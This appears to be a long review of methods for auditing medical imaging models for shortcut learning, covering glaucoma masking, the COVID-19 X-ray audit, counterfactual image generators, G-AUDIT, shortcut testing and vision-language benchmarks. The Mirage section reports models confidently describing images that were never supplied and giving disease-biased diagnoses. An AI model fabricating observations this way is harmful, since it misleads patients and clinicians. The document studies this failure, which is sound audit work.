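The same study repeated the experiment on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc. A cup that is large relative to the disc suggests glaucoma, but the size of the disc alone does not.

| What the model saw in training and testing | AUC |
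|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc hidden along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden by a rectangle | 0.44 |

As one would hope, the model performs best when it sees only the disc and at about chance when the disc is hidden. An auditor who ran no further tests would probably pass it.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the mask around the disc for one class of patients only, which exposed a ring of surrounding retina. This didn't change the disc or the cup, or the ratio that doctors use. For the model trained on discs alone, the AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried and stayed there. The model was responding to the size of the visible patch, which in its training images was the size of the disc.

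Masking didn't reveal this shortcut because it lies inside the region the model should be using. Hiding the disc hides both its size and the cup, so performance collapses whichever one the model was using. For the same reason, masking the lung wouldn't reveal that a model relies on a chest drain crossing it.

The researchers ran the size test on models trained with masks, so it gives reason to suspect that the model trained on full photographs also relies on disc size, but doesn't prove it. A SHAP heat map highlighted the disc, which is the right place, but couldn't show whether the model was using the disc's size or the cup-to-disc ratio. It also highlighted the edges of the photographs, which look different in each of the three cameras used. Disc size varies between populations, so a model that relies on it could do worse for patients from populations that are rare in the training data.

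### An audit of COVID-19 detectors

Masks test a region, but an auditor usually wants to know about a particular object. The best-known audit to test individual objects examined networks built in the first months of the pandemic to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. Several papers had reported high accuracy, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that the networks were recognising where the films came from (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

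Their suspicion came from how the earlier teams had collected their data. COVID-19 was new and films of it were scarce, so the teams took positive films from one source and negative films from another. The audit copied this approach in Dataset I and built a fairer-looking Dataset II from a single Spanish region:

| | Films without COVID-19 | Films with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 films of 30,805 patients, from the NIH Clinical Center | 408 films of 262 patients, from journal figures and websites |
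| Dataset II | 96,270 films of 63,939 patients, from one hospital in Valencia | 1,596 films of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals in the same region |

In Dataset I, the source predicts the diagnosis perfectly. A network that could only tell a journal figure from a hospital film would have an AUC of 1 on new images from the same sources, without detecting any sign of COVID-19. Joseph Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in an account by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. Such confounding also rules out some of the methods described earlier. Worst-group accuracy needs patients whose diagnosis differs from the one the shortcut predicts, but Dataset I has none, so two of the four groups are empty. OSCAR's balanced reference model is impossible for the same reason.

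The earlier teams had mostly published instructions for building their networks, not the finished networks. So the auditors built a representative network and varied it to produce hundreds of networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The main design was DenseNet-121, which several of the earlier teams had used.

**Performance at other hospitals.** The networks did very well on new films from the dataset they had trained on, but those trained on Dataset I lost half their performance on Dataset II. Half presumably means half the gap between a perfect score and guessing, such as a drop in AUC from 1.0 to 0.75. Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I. This surprised the researchers, who had expected films from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

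A drop like this can have other causes. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks, in case large ones were more prone to learning shortcuts, but the drop did not shrink. They also considered that the two datasets might define the disease differently. Films picked for a journal figure probably show obvious disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps nothing visible on the film. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

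The audit made attribution maps using expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of relying on one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on journal figures, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one positive film, only the diaphragm was highlighted. Radiologists don't routinely look at these areas for signs of COVID-19, but patient position and beam direction differed between the sources.

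**What the generated images showed.** The researchers then trained a CycleGAN, a pair of generator networks that translate images between two collections. Generator G turns a negative film x into one that looks positive, and generator F turns a positive film y into one that looks negative. Each generator has an opponent, called a discriminator, that tries to distinguish its output from real films. For G and its discriminator D, the objective is

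E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

where D(y) is the probability, according to the discriminator, that film y is a real positive one. Training adjusts D to raise this quantity and G to lower it, so G's films become harder and harder to distinguish from real ones. F has a matching objective. A third part keeps each new film close to the original by requiring that a round trip bring the film back:

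E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The generators made the lungs more opaque to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, which matches what radiologists look for. They also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the film's borders.

These formulas don't include the COVID-19 classifier. A CycleGAN learns what separates two collections of films, and a classifier might use all of those differences or only one. The researchers therefore ran the generated films through their classifiers, which reliably gave the opposite answer from the one they gave for the original film. They concluded that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers used. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a film with cloudier lungs, a new marker and brighter borders might change the answer because of any one of the three. In the toy pneumothorax model,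 a generator that added both a drain and a lung edge would raise the probability from 12% to 88%, but the new image alone would not show that the drain caused most of the increase.

To test the effect of the left-right marker separately, the researchers cut it out of a positive film and a negative film and exchanged the two markers. The model's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive film, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative film, which multiplies them by about a million.

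Cutting and pasting could disturb a network by itself, whatever the patch contains. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They then calculated

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random swaps and r is how many of them moved the output further than the marker did. For the positive film, p was about 0.001, so no random patch had as large an effect. For the negative film it was 0.005, so four random patches had a larger one. It is remarkable that an arbitrary patch could multiply the odds by more than a million, and without the control nobody could have said whether the marker was special.

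Shoulders tended to sit at the top edge of the positive films and slightly lower in the negative ones, so the researchers used a different edit to test them. When they moved the shoulders of a negative film into the top corners, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced when moved to the same corners. The attribution map highlighted the shoulders only after the move, so, as with the toy model's missing drain, the map of the original film did not show that their position mattered.

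These tests are strong evidence that the networks relied on markers and shoulder position in the films the researchers edited. However, the p-values come from comparing patches within a single film, so they don't measure how many patients' results depend on the marker. Janizek says in the Allen School account that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of films and that problems become clear only over many.

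### Shortcuts that hold at the next hospital

**External validation** means testing a model on data from hospitals that did not supply its training data. It first exposed the problem with the COVID-19 networks, but DeGrave and colleagues argue, as Zech and colleagues did, that it can miss shortcuts that also work at the new hospitals. For example, if men are more likely than women to test positive at both the old and new hospitals, a network that infers sex from the X-ray will score above chance at both without detecting any disease.

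To check whether this could happen, they trained networks to recognise the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, and these still worked well on films from the other dataset. The difference in patients' positions was also the same way round in both datasets. A COVID-19 network could therefore use sex, beam direction or position to keep up its score in a new hospital. The marker and shoulder tests had already shown that position, at least, affected the output.

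From this the researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from detecting COVID-19. They reason that the half that disappeared came from shortcuts that failed to transfer, and that some of the remaining half must come from shortcuts that did transfer. This is plausible, but they assume that none of the lost half came from real evidence of the disease that happened to look different in Spain, and nobody measured how much of the remaining half was due to sex, position or the beam. The results do establish the narrower claim that a good score at another hospital doesn't prove a model is using evidence from the lungs.

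The episode probably did little direct harm. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors rarely if ever used such networks clinically, since they normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had obtained COVID-Net, one of the published networks, but it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

### Generating an image that changes the answer

The classifier under audit can also guide a generator to produce a **counterfactual image**, a version of an image altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes counterfactual images as giving users a completely different kind of information from a heat map.

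Weng, Pegios and colleagues, in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, describe the objective behind an earlier method called DiME. Given an image x, the generator looks for a new image x′ that minimises

λ_c L_c(x′) + λ₁‖x′ − x‖₁ + λ_p L_perc(x′, x)

L_c is the classifier's error when the desired answer is treated as correct, so lowering it pushes the classifier's output towards that answer. The next term adds up the changes to all the pixels. L_perc measures how much the two images differ in another network's features, which is closer than the pixel total to how different they look to a person. The λs set how much each term counts.

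None of these terms makes the result look like a real radiograph. An optimiser that could change the pixels freely would usually find an adversarial example, an image that gets a different answer because of a pattern too faint for a person to notice. DiME avoids most of these by using a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. DiME adds some noise to the radiograph, then uses the diffusion model to remove it, adjusting each step slightly to lower the objective.

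Adding a drain is the only way to raise the toy pneumothorax model's score for the untreated patient's film above 50%. A good counterfactual image would therefore include a drain, providing evidence that the same patient's heat map could not.

But a counterfactual shows only one way to change the answer. If removing either of two shortcuts would be enough, the objective favours the smaller edit. Once the answer has changed, the objective gives little reward for further edits, so the other shortcut may stay hidden until someone generates more images.

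### Asking dermatologists what changed

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee later worked with Cai and others on *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), which used counterfactuals to look for shortcuts without specifying them in advance. The study examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. A generative model altered skin images in ways that changed the classifiers' responses, and dermatologists described the alterations in medical terms.

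Some of the cues that influenced the classifiers were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) reports that the pinkness of the skin around the lesion, or the presence of hair, influenced one or more of the classifiers. Darker images and cooler colours affected another classifier's output. DeGrave notes that pinkness may come from the lighting or the camera's colour balance.

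Colour balance has no location for a heat map to mark, but a person comparing two versions of a mole image side by side can see that one is pinker. Nobody had to suspect colour beforehand, so this method is one of the few that could find a shortcut no one had thought to record. However, it takes dermatologists' time and only finds changes that they can see and describe.

It also has the same problem as the COVID-19 generators. If an altered image has pinker skin and fewer hairs, the dermatologists may list both, even if the classifier responds to only one. An auditor can check each feature with a simpler edit, such as changing the photograph's colour balance, which takes seconds in an image editor and leaves the hairs unchanged.

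### Adding and removing a chosen shortcut

When an auditor already suspects a particular shortcut, such as a pacemaker, Weng and colleagues suggest directing the generator with a separate classifier trained to recognise it. They use this classifier to generate a version of each film with the pacemaker removed or added, then run both versions through the diagnostic model and compare its outputs. The diagnostic model is not used to make the images, so any change in its output is a finding rather than something the generator was directed to produce.

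Their method, FastDiME, also makes this affordable. To guide each step, DiME needs a clean image to show the classifier, and it gets one by running the rest of the diffusion process, every time. FastDiME estimates the clean image directly. A noisy image is a known mixture of a clean image and noise,

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ᾱ_t says how much of the clean image is left at step t. The diffusion model already estimates the noise ε, so one line of arithmetic gives an estimate of x₀. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took about 46 minutes, compared with over 12 hours for DiME. FastDiME also compares its estimate with the original as it goes, finds the areas that differ most, and restores the original everywhere else. This suits pacemakers and drains, which occupy a small part of the film.

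To test whether the measurement works, Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic networks on data with known amounts of confounding. The shortcut was present in 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased training images, and in 0%, 25% or 50% of the others. The table's last column shows how much the network's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed on average when FastDiME added or removed the shortcut.

| Diagnosis and shortcut | Diseased images with shortcut | AUC, test data like the training data | AUC, balanced test data | Average change in output |
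|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

Within each pair, the output changed more in the networks with stronger confounding, as it should if the method measures reliance. Comparing changes between pairs is much less informative. The output changed by 0.13 in a pneumothorax network whose training data were completely confounded, and by 0.12 in a heart network whose data were balanced. An auditor who has only one network and measures 0.12 can't tell whether its training data were confounded or balanced.

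The direction of the change helps distinguish reliance on pacemakers from disturbance caused by the editing. In the balanced heart network, adding a pacemaker and removing one each changed the average output by no more than 0.02, so the 0.12 change consisted of rises and falls that cancelled out. That looks more like disturbance than reliance. In the completely confounded heart network, removing pacemakers lowered the average output by 0.40 and adding them raised it by 0.26.

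In the completely confounded pneumothorax network, adding a chest drain raised the output by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. This network's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when drains stopped predicting the disease, so it certainly relied on the drains or something associated with them. The generator may have erased the obvious part of the tube but left traces that the network could still detect, or treated patients' X-rays may differ in other ways too. An auditor who only removed drains would have come close to clearing a badly confounded network, so it is worth testing both additions and removals.

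### Edits that change too much

An edit can also make a sound model appear to be gaming its task. Image generators learn from the same kind of data as the models under audit, where films without drains usually show healthy lungs. A generator that removes a drain may therefore also re-expand the collapsed lung. For example, a sound model might ignore drains and compute its log odds as −2 + 4 × lung edge. If the edit erases the lung edge along with the drain, the probability falls from 88% to 12%, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model relied on the drain.

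Weng and colleagues acknowledge this risk. To reduce it, they trained the shortcut classifier for medical images only on patients with the disease, so that it could not learn to recognise drains by the collapsed lung, and they restricted edits to a small area. They still found that some edits changed more than the target, and they leave the problem of correlations learned by the generator to future work. Their shortcut classifier also needs labelled examples of the shortcut, and FastDiME is currently meant for localised objects, which rules out sex, age and scanner noise.

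Making the images more realistic would not solve this. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual images of the retina from real ones. If an edit removed the collapsed lung along with the drain, the film would still look realistic, because it would resemble a healthy chest. A radiologist comparing it with the original should notice that the lung edge has gone, but is unlikely to notice a slight change in the grain of the film, which a network might also respond to.

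## Testing for shortcuts through data and retraining

An auditor can also look for shortcuts by examining the data or retraining the model, without editing images or explaining single predictions. Before a model is trained, the auditor can check whether most patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain and few others do. If a trained model performs unevenly because it encodes a cue, retraining it to encode that cue less should make its performance more even. Methods based on these ideas are alternatives to explanations, but they can also be used to check them.

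### Scoring the attributes of a dataset

G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University with the US Food and Drug Administration, examines a dataset instead of a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, a preprint later published in *npj Digital Medicine*, give every recorded attribute two scores. **Utility** is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, the same quantity that underlies the leakage score for concept bottlenecks:

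I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. The drain in the constructed set of 1,000 radiographs scores about 0.48 on a scale where an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

**Detectability** is how well a network can read the attribute from the image. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute, collect its predictions Â for images outside its training set, and compute I(A; Â). An attribute is a risk only if both scores are high. A billing code might predict the diagnosis perfectly, but an image model can't use it if the image contains no trace of it.

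A network might predict drains by recognising collapsed lungs, since the two usually occur together. When the disease shapes the image, as it does here, G-AUDIT avoids this by training separate networks on patients with and without the disease. It doesn't split the data when the label depends on the input, because splitting can then create false associations. For example, among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious illness, even if injury and illness are unrelated in general.

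As the preprint describes it, G-AUDIT then pools the two networks' predictions, which can inflate detectability. In the constructed set, one network could predict "drain" for every pneumothorax patient and the other "no drain" for everyone else. The drain would then get a detectability of 0.48 even though neither network had used the image. Scoring the two groups separately would avoid this. The error is small when utility is low, as it was in the preprint's test on skin images.

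That test used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same size, but the network could still recover the original dimensions. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a skin-image dataset from two clinics that used different cameras, where one clinic mainly treated high-risk patients.

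Even a mark with a utility of 0.05 can do harm. If the two classes are equally common, a mark that agrees with the label in 63% of images has about that utility. Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to images, varied how often it agreed with the label, and tested the trained models on images where it always disagreed. At the utilities in the table's first rows, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark kept its usual relationship to the label. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and no real hospital has only patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

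G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature, for instance, appeared as a negative number. Treatments such as norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, were also highly detectable. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to clinical experts to decide whether such an attribute is a shortcut.

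The best evidence that the two scores predict which artefacts will bias a model comes from an earlier version of the method. *Data AUDIT* (2023) inserted artefacts into medical images and trained hundreds of models on them. The scores reliably identified artefacts that biased the models, including some that were nearly invisible. Real datasets don't come with a list of known artefacts to check the scores against.

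### Retraining a model to encode less

G-AUDIT measures what a model could learn from a dataset. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an attribute affects a model's behaviour by training many versions of the model that encode the attribute to different degrees. If the versions that encode it more strongly are also less fair, the attribute is probably contributing to the unfairness.

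Brown and colleagues ran their main experiments on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, with age as the attribute. Because age can be legitimate evidence, they count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

The study began with ordinary models for detecting pleural effusion, atelectasis and any abnormality. A linear probe on the models' activations estimated patients' ages with an average error of 11.3 to 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for every patient gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The models therefore encoded age, though not strongly.

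The researchers measured unfairness by fitting one curve to a model's chance of detecting the disease at each age and another to its chance of a false alarm. They averaged the sizes of the two slopes to get a score called separation. The ordinary models scored 0.01 to 0.02, which means the odds change by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2 per decade of age (e^(10s) for a separation of s).

To vary how strongly a model encodes age, they gave it a second output that predicts age. Both outputs share most of the network, and each training step changes the shared part according to

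∇(disease error) + s × ∇(age error)

Here s is a scaling factor, not the separation. A positive s pushes the shared part to encode age, and a negative s pushes it to discard age. The researchers trained five models at each of 25 values of s, for a total of 125. They computed the rank correlation between age error and separation across the models with an AUC of at least 0.8. A larger age error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation suggests a shortcut.

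They also removed selected patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion:

| Training data | Average age gap, with and without effusion | Average AUC | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | roughly none | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The test produced the expected results for the biased and balanced data. The models with the clearest shortcut had the highest AUC, so a developer choosing by AUC alone would have picked the biased training set. Discarding age roughly halved the separation of the models trained on that set and reduced their performance only slightly.

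Brown and colleagues then compared models that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average separation was 0.0016 for models trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for models trained on biased data. These correspond to changes in the odds of about 2% and 47% per decade of age. A probe would have given about the same result for both groups, which is strong evidence against using encoding alone to measure harm.

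The researchers also tested whether race affected a model that detects enlarged hearts on CheXpert films. They measured encoding by how accurately a probe predicted race, so here the positive correlation of 0.469 suggests a shortcut. Some retrained models were fairer than the original and performed just as well.

### When encoding did not explain the unfairness

A skin-disease model gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model encoded age well, with an error of 9.58 years. It also detected acne much less often in older patients. Its separation was 0.058 to 0.076, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.1 per decade of age.

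The correlation between age error and separation was only −0.177 (p = 0.075), so Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than this apparent shortcut probably caused most of the unfairness. Acne may look different in older patients, for example, or the training data may include too few of them. If so, making the model encode age less would not help, and the developers should collect more images of older patients with acne.

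The conclusion is reasonable but less secure than it sounds. The researchers treat the correlation of −0.224 for effusion in the original data as evidence of a shortcut. The correlation for acne is close to that, and they interpret the two differently because the p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05. The p-value also depends on the number of models trained, so the same acne correlation would have been significant with a few dozen more models. The correlation of −0.668 in the biased data is much more convincing.

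Brown and colleagues say their test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how strong it is. The test can also mislead if the retrained models don't vary widely in how strongly they encode age, or if some groups of patients are too small. Forcing a model to discard age may damage other information it needs. Among models trained on the original effusion data, those that encoded age less were slightly fairer but less accurate, so they may have become fairer partly because they got worse overall.

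### Counting how many detectors agree

Retraining 125 models takes a lot of computing, so an auditor may prefer to examine the finished model. ShortKit-ML, the toolkit by Cajas and colleagues, combines more than 20 detection methods, including probes, clustering, statistical comparisons between groups, fairness measures, signs of unusual behaviour during training, and explanation methods such as Grad-CAM and SpRAy. The toolkit reports the share of methods that detect a shortcut in the model's activations.

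To test this approach, the researchers generated random numbers in place of activations and shifted a few of them so that they differed between two groups of simulated patients. When the shift was 0.2 standard deviations, 5 of the 12 methods detected it. At 0.8 and above, 8 did, and the other 4 never detected anything. Requiring at least 7 methods to agree eliminated false alarms on pure noise but missed the smallest shift.

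The methods agreed less on real chest X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection, 5 or 6 of 13 methods detected sex, and 5 detected age and race. Without the three methods that flag even pure noise, 2 to 4 of the remaining 10 detected sex, and 2 or 3 detected age and race.

Even these lower counts are too high. A fourth method, which looks at frequency patterns, flags every set of random numbers once there are 512 numbers per image, and RAD-DINO, one of the networks tested, produces 768. If we also exclude that method, the only evidence that RAD-DINO encodes age or race in MIMIC-CXR comes from a single clustering method.

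Counting votes can also hide a clear result. Only 6 of the 13 methods detected sex in RAD-DINO's activations for MIMIC-CXR, too few to pass the seven-vote rule. But one of the six, a probe, identified sex almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.990. An auditor who wants to know whether a network encodes sex should trust that probe over the vote. Cajas and colleagues argue that disagreement between methods shows how a network encodes an attribute, since probes found sex but not race. That may be right, but some of the methods that did find race would also have found it in noise.

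### What each method needs and what it misses

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | a dataset with labels and recorded attributes | a model could use the attribute | attributes that predict the label only in combination |
| Shortcut testing | the training data, recorded attributes and the right to retrain | models trained this way become less fair as they encode the attribute more | unfairness that doesn't rise or fall steadily with age |
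| ShortKit-ML | the model's activations for labelled patients | the model may encode the attribute | whether the output depends on it |

G-AUDIT scores one attribute at a time, so it could miss a shortcut that depends on two attributes together. If one clinic saw more cancers before 2015 and another saw more afterward, the clinic and the year might each have a utility near zero, though together they predict the label well. Shortcut testing fits slopes to age, so it could miss a model that performs equally badly for the youngest and oldest patients and well for everyone in between.

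The methods can also disagree about the same attribute. G-AUDIT would probably rank age as a high risk in the acne data, because age predicts the diagnosis and networks can detect it from the images, but shortcut testing found no clear sign that encoding age caused the unfairness. The model may still have used age in a way that didn't affect fairness. For effusion in the original data, G-AUDIT might rank age as a low risk, because an average age gap of 3.1 years suggests low utility, but shortcut testing still found a weak effect.

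A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it and may never see its training data, so it can't use shortcut testing or OSCAR's reference models. It can still run G-AUDIT on its own test data. If drains predict pneumothorax there too, a good score on those data doesn't show that the model uses the lung edge. G-AUDIT can therefore help catch possible shortcuts that external validation misses because the hospitals share them. For this, the hospital must have recorded which patients have drains.

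All three methods need that kind of record. Earlier researchers found the chest-drain shortcut by inspecting images. Drenkow and colleagues claim that G-AUDIT would have exposed it automatically, but it could have done so only if someone had first labelled the drains. A recorded attribute sometimes stands in for an unrecorded one, as image height probably did for the camera, but an auditor can't count on this.

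Published evaluations often omit even basic patient details. ICT&health's *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* describes a review of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Of those studies, 392 gave the number of patients in at least one demographic group, but only 83 reported the product's performance by group.

In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022), Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues tried to detect shortcuts without any recorded attributes. They reasoned that a network with an easy cue can discard most of the image, so its internal representation should contain less information about the input. To test this, they trained a network to separate odd from even handwritten digits, with a white patch in the corner of every even digit's image. The information in the representation rose at first, then fell sharply as the network began to rely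 on the patch.

The fall was much smaller when only 80% or 90% of the even digits had the patch. This matters for medicine, where shortcuts such as chest drains rarely match the diagnosis perfectly. The method also relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, and the researchers tested it only on digits and photographs of faces. They recognised the effect by comparing training with and without the shortcut, but an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no clean dataset to compare with.

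## Medical models that read and write text

The models discussed so far turn an image into a score. A **vision-language model** takes an image and a typed question and replies in words, and some of these models write whole radiology reports. The added text creates more possible shortcuts. A model may answer yes to "Is there a pneumothorax?" because the questions in its training data usually named findings that were present. On a multiple-choice exam, it may pick the longest option because the right answer is often the longest. The model can also give reasons for its answers, but it generates those reasons as text too, so they may not reflect how it reached the answer.

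### Exam questions that don't need the picture

Developers often compare medical models on multiple-choice questions about images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited 7,706 such questions from six collections. They count a cue as a shortcut only if it lets a model avoid the evidence that the question is meant to test. A chest tube may be the correct answer to one question and give away the answer to another. They therefore grade each suspected cue by how much evidence there is against it:

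1. **Screened:** a rule or a language model has flagged the cue.
2. **Ablation-supported:** models can still answer the question when part of the input is missing.
3. **Repair-supported:** editing out the cue changes the models' answers.
4. **Expert-validated:** medical experts agree that the edit weakened the shortcut and left the medicine sound.

The second grade shows that a model could answer without the intended evidence, but only the third provides evidence that models rely on the cue itself.

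The researchers gave 13 configurations of openly available models different parts of each question:

| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Without the image, the models' scores fell by less than 9 points. Some of the 54% reflects legitimate medical reasoning, because a question often describes the patient's symptoms, and a doctor could make a good guess from those too. High scores from the answer options alone are harder to justify. On MedThinkVQA, one of the six collections, a program trained on the options and details such as the name of the source scored 58%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

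For the third grade, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite the answer options while keeping the same right answer. In 306 questions, the right answer had been noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and making the options more alike lowered average accuracy by 6.6 points. Removing giveaway words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered it by 3.5 points. Removing wording about place or direction that gave away the right answer lowered it by 4.8 points. The last two tests used 101 questions each.

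Accuracy could also fall because the edits made the questions harder, so the researchers checked which wrong answers the models chose. In the length test, models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. General confusion would not produce that pattern, but the rewriting could if it made some wrong options more medically convincing. Wang and colleagues accept that this may have contributed. Reviewers found 142 of 150 sampled repairs medically valid.

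The researchers also used filtering and repair to build a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, which gives the paper its name. The models scored 5.2% on it without images and 12.3% when given only the answer options. Both scores are below the 20% or so expected from guessing on five-option questions. The 5.2% suggests either that the selection favoured questions whose text misleads these models or that the models often refused to answer. Even with everything provided, they scored only 26.6%. When the researchers classified 70 errors, the largest group, 29, came from problems with the question or its data. A low score on this set may therefore reflect the choice and quality of the questions as much as a model's ability to read images.

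### Withholding or swapping the image

The leading commercial models also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks, three of them medical. They removed the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. This percentage includes lucky guesses. For example, a model whose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 50% to 25% without images has kept half its accuracy by chance.

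On a separate set of questions about missing images, every model tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues also repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from images that did not exist. Its answers were heavily biased towards disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails, a user might therefore get a diagnosis instead of an error message.

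When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they left out the image without saying so. An auditor who checks a benchmark by asking models to guess may therefore underestimate how many of the questions the models can answer without the images.

The same team then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark's text therefore contains enough cues to earn a top score, but the other models may not have used them, since the small model was trained specifically to find them.

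Removing an image also creates an unusual situation, and some models simply decline to answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, mostly avoided this by swapping in another patient's film. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Where a question asked whether a finding was present and the system had answered correctly, they tried one replacement film with the same correct answer and one with the opposite answer. A system that reads the film should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. The score is therefore

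share of answers changed by the opposite film − share changed by the matching film

| System | Changed by matching film | Changed by opposite film | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier using RAD-DINO | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

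LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question. Mistral changed its answer about as often when it should have kept it as when it should have changed it. Both had lower overall accuracy than a text-only version of MedGemma, which scored 55.3% without any images. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, mainly because it nearly always answers yes. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50–73% for the systems.

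A good swap score shows that a system uses the image, but not that it uses the right part. In the constructed set of 1,000 radiographs, 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain and 5% of the others do, so swapping a film for one with the opposite diagnosis usually changes whether a drain is present too. A model that detected only drains would score 75 on this test, far above anything in the table. An auditor could expose such a model with replacement films that differ in the disease but match on the drain. Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, which tests more directly whether a system relies on the finding itself. The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on that region than when it didn't, so an auditor can't use confidence to identify the correct answers that depended on it.

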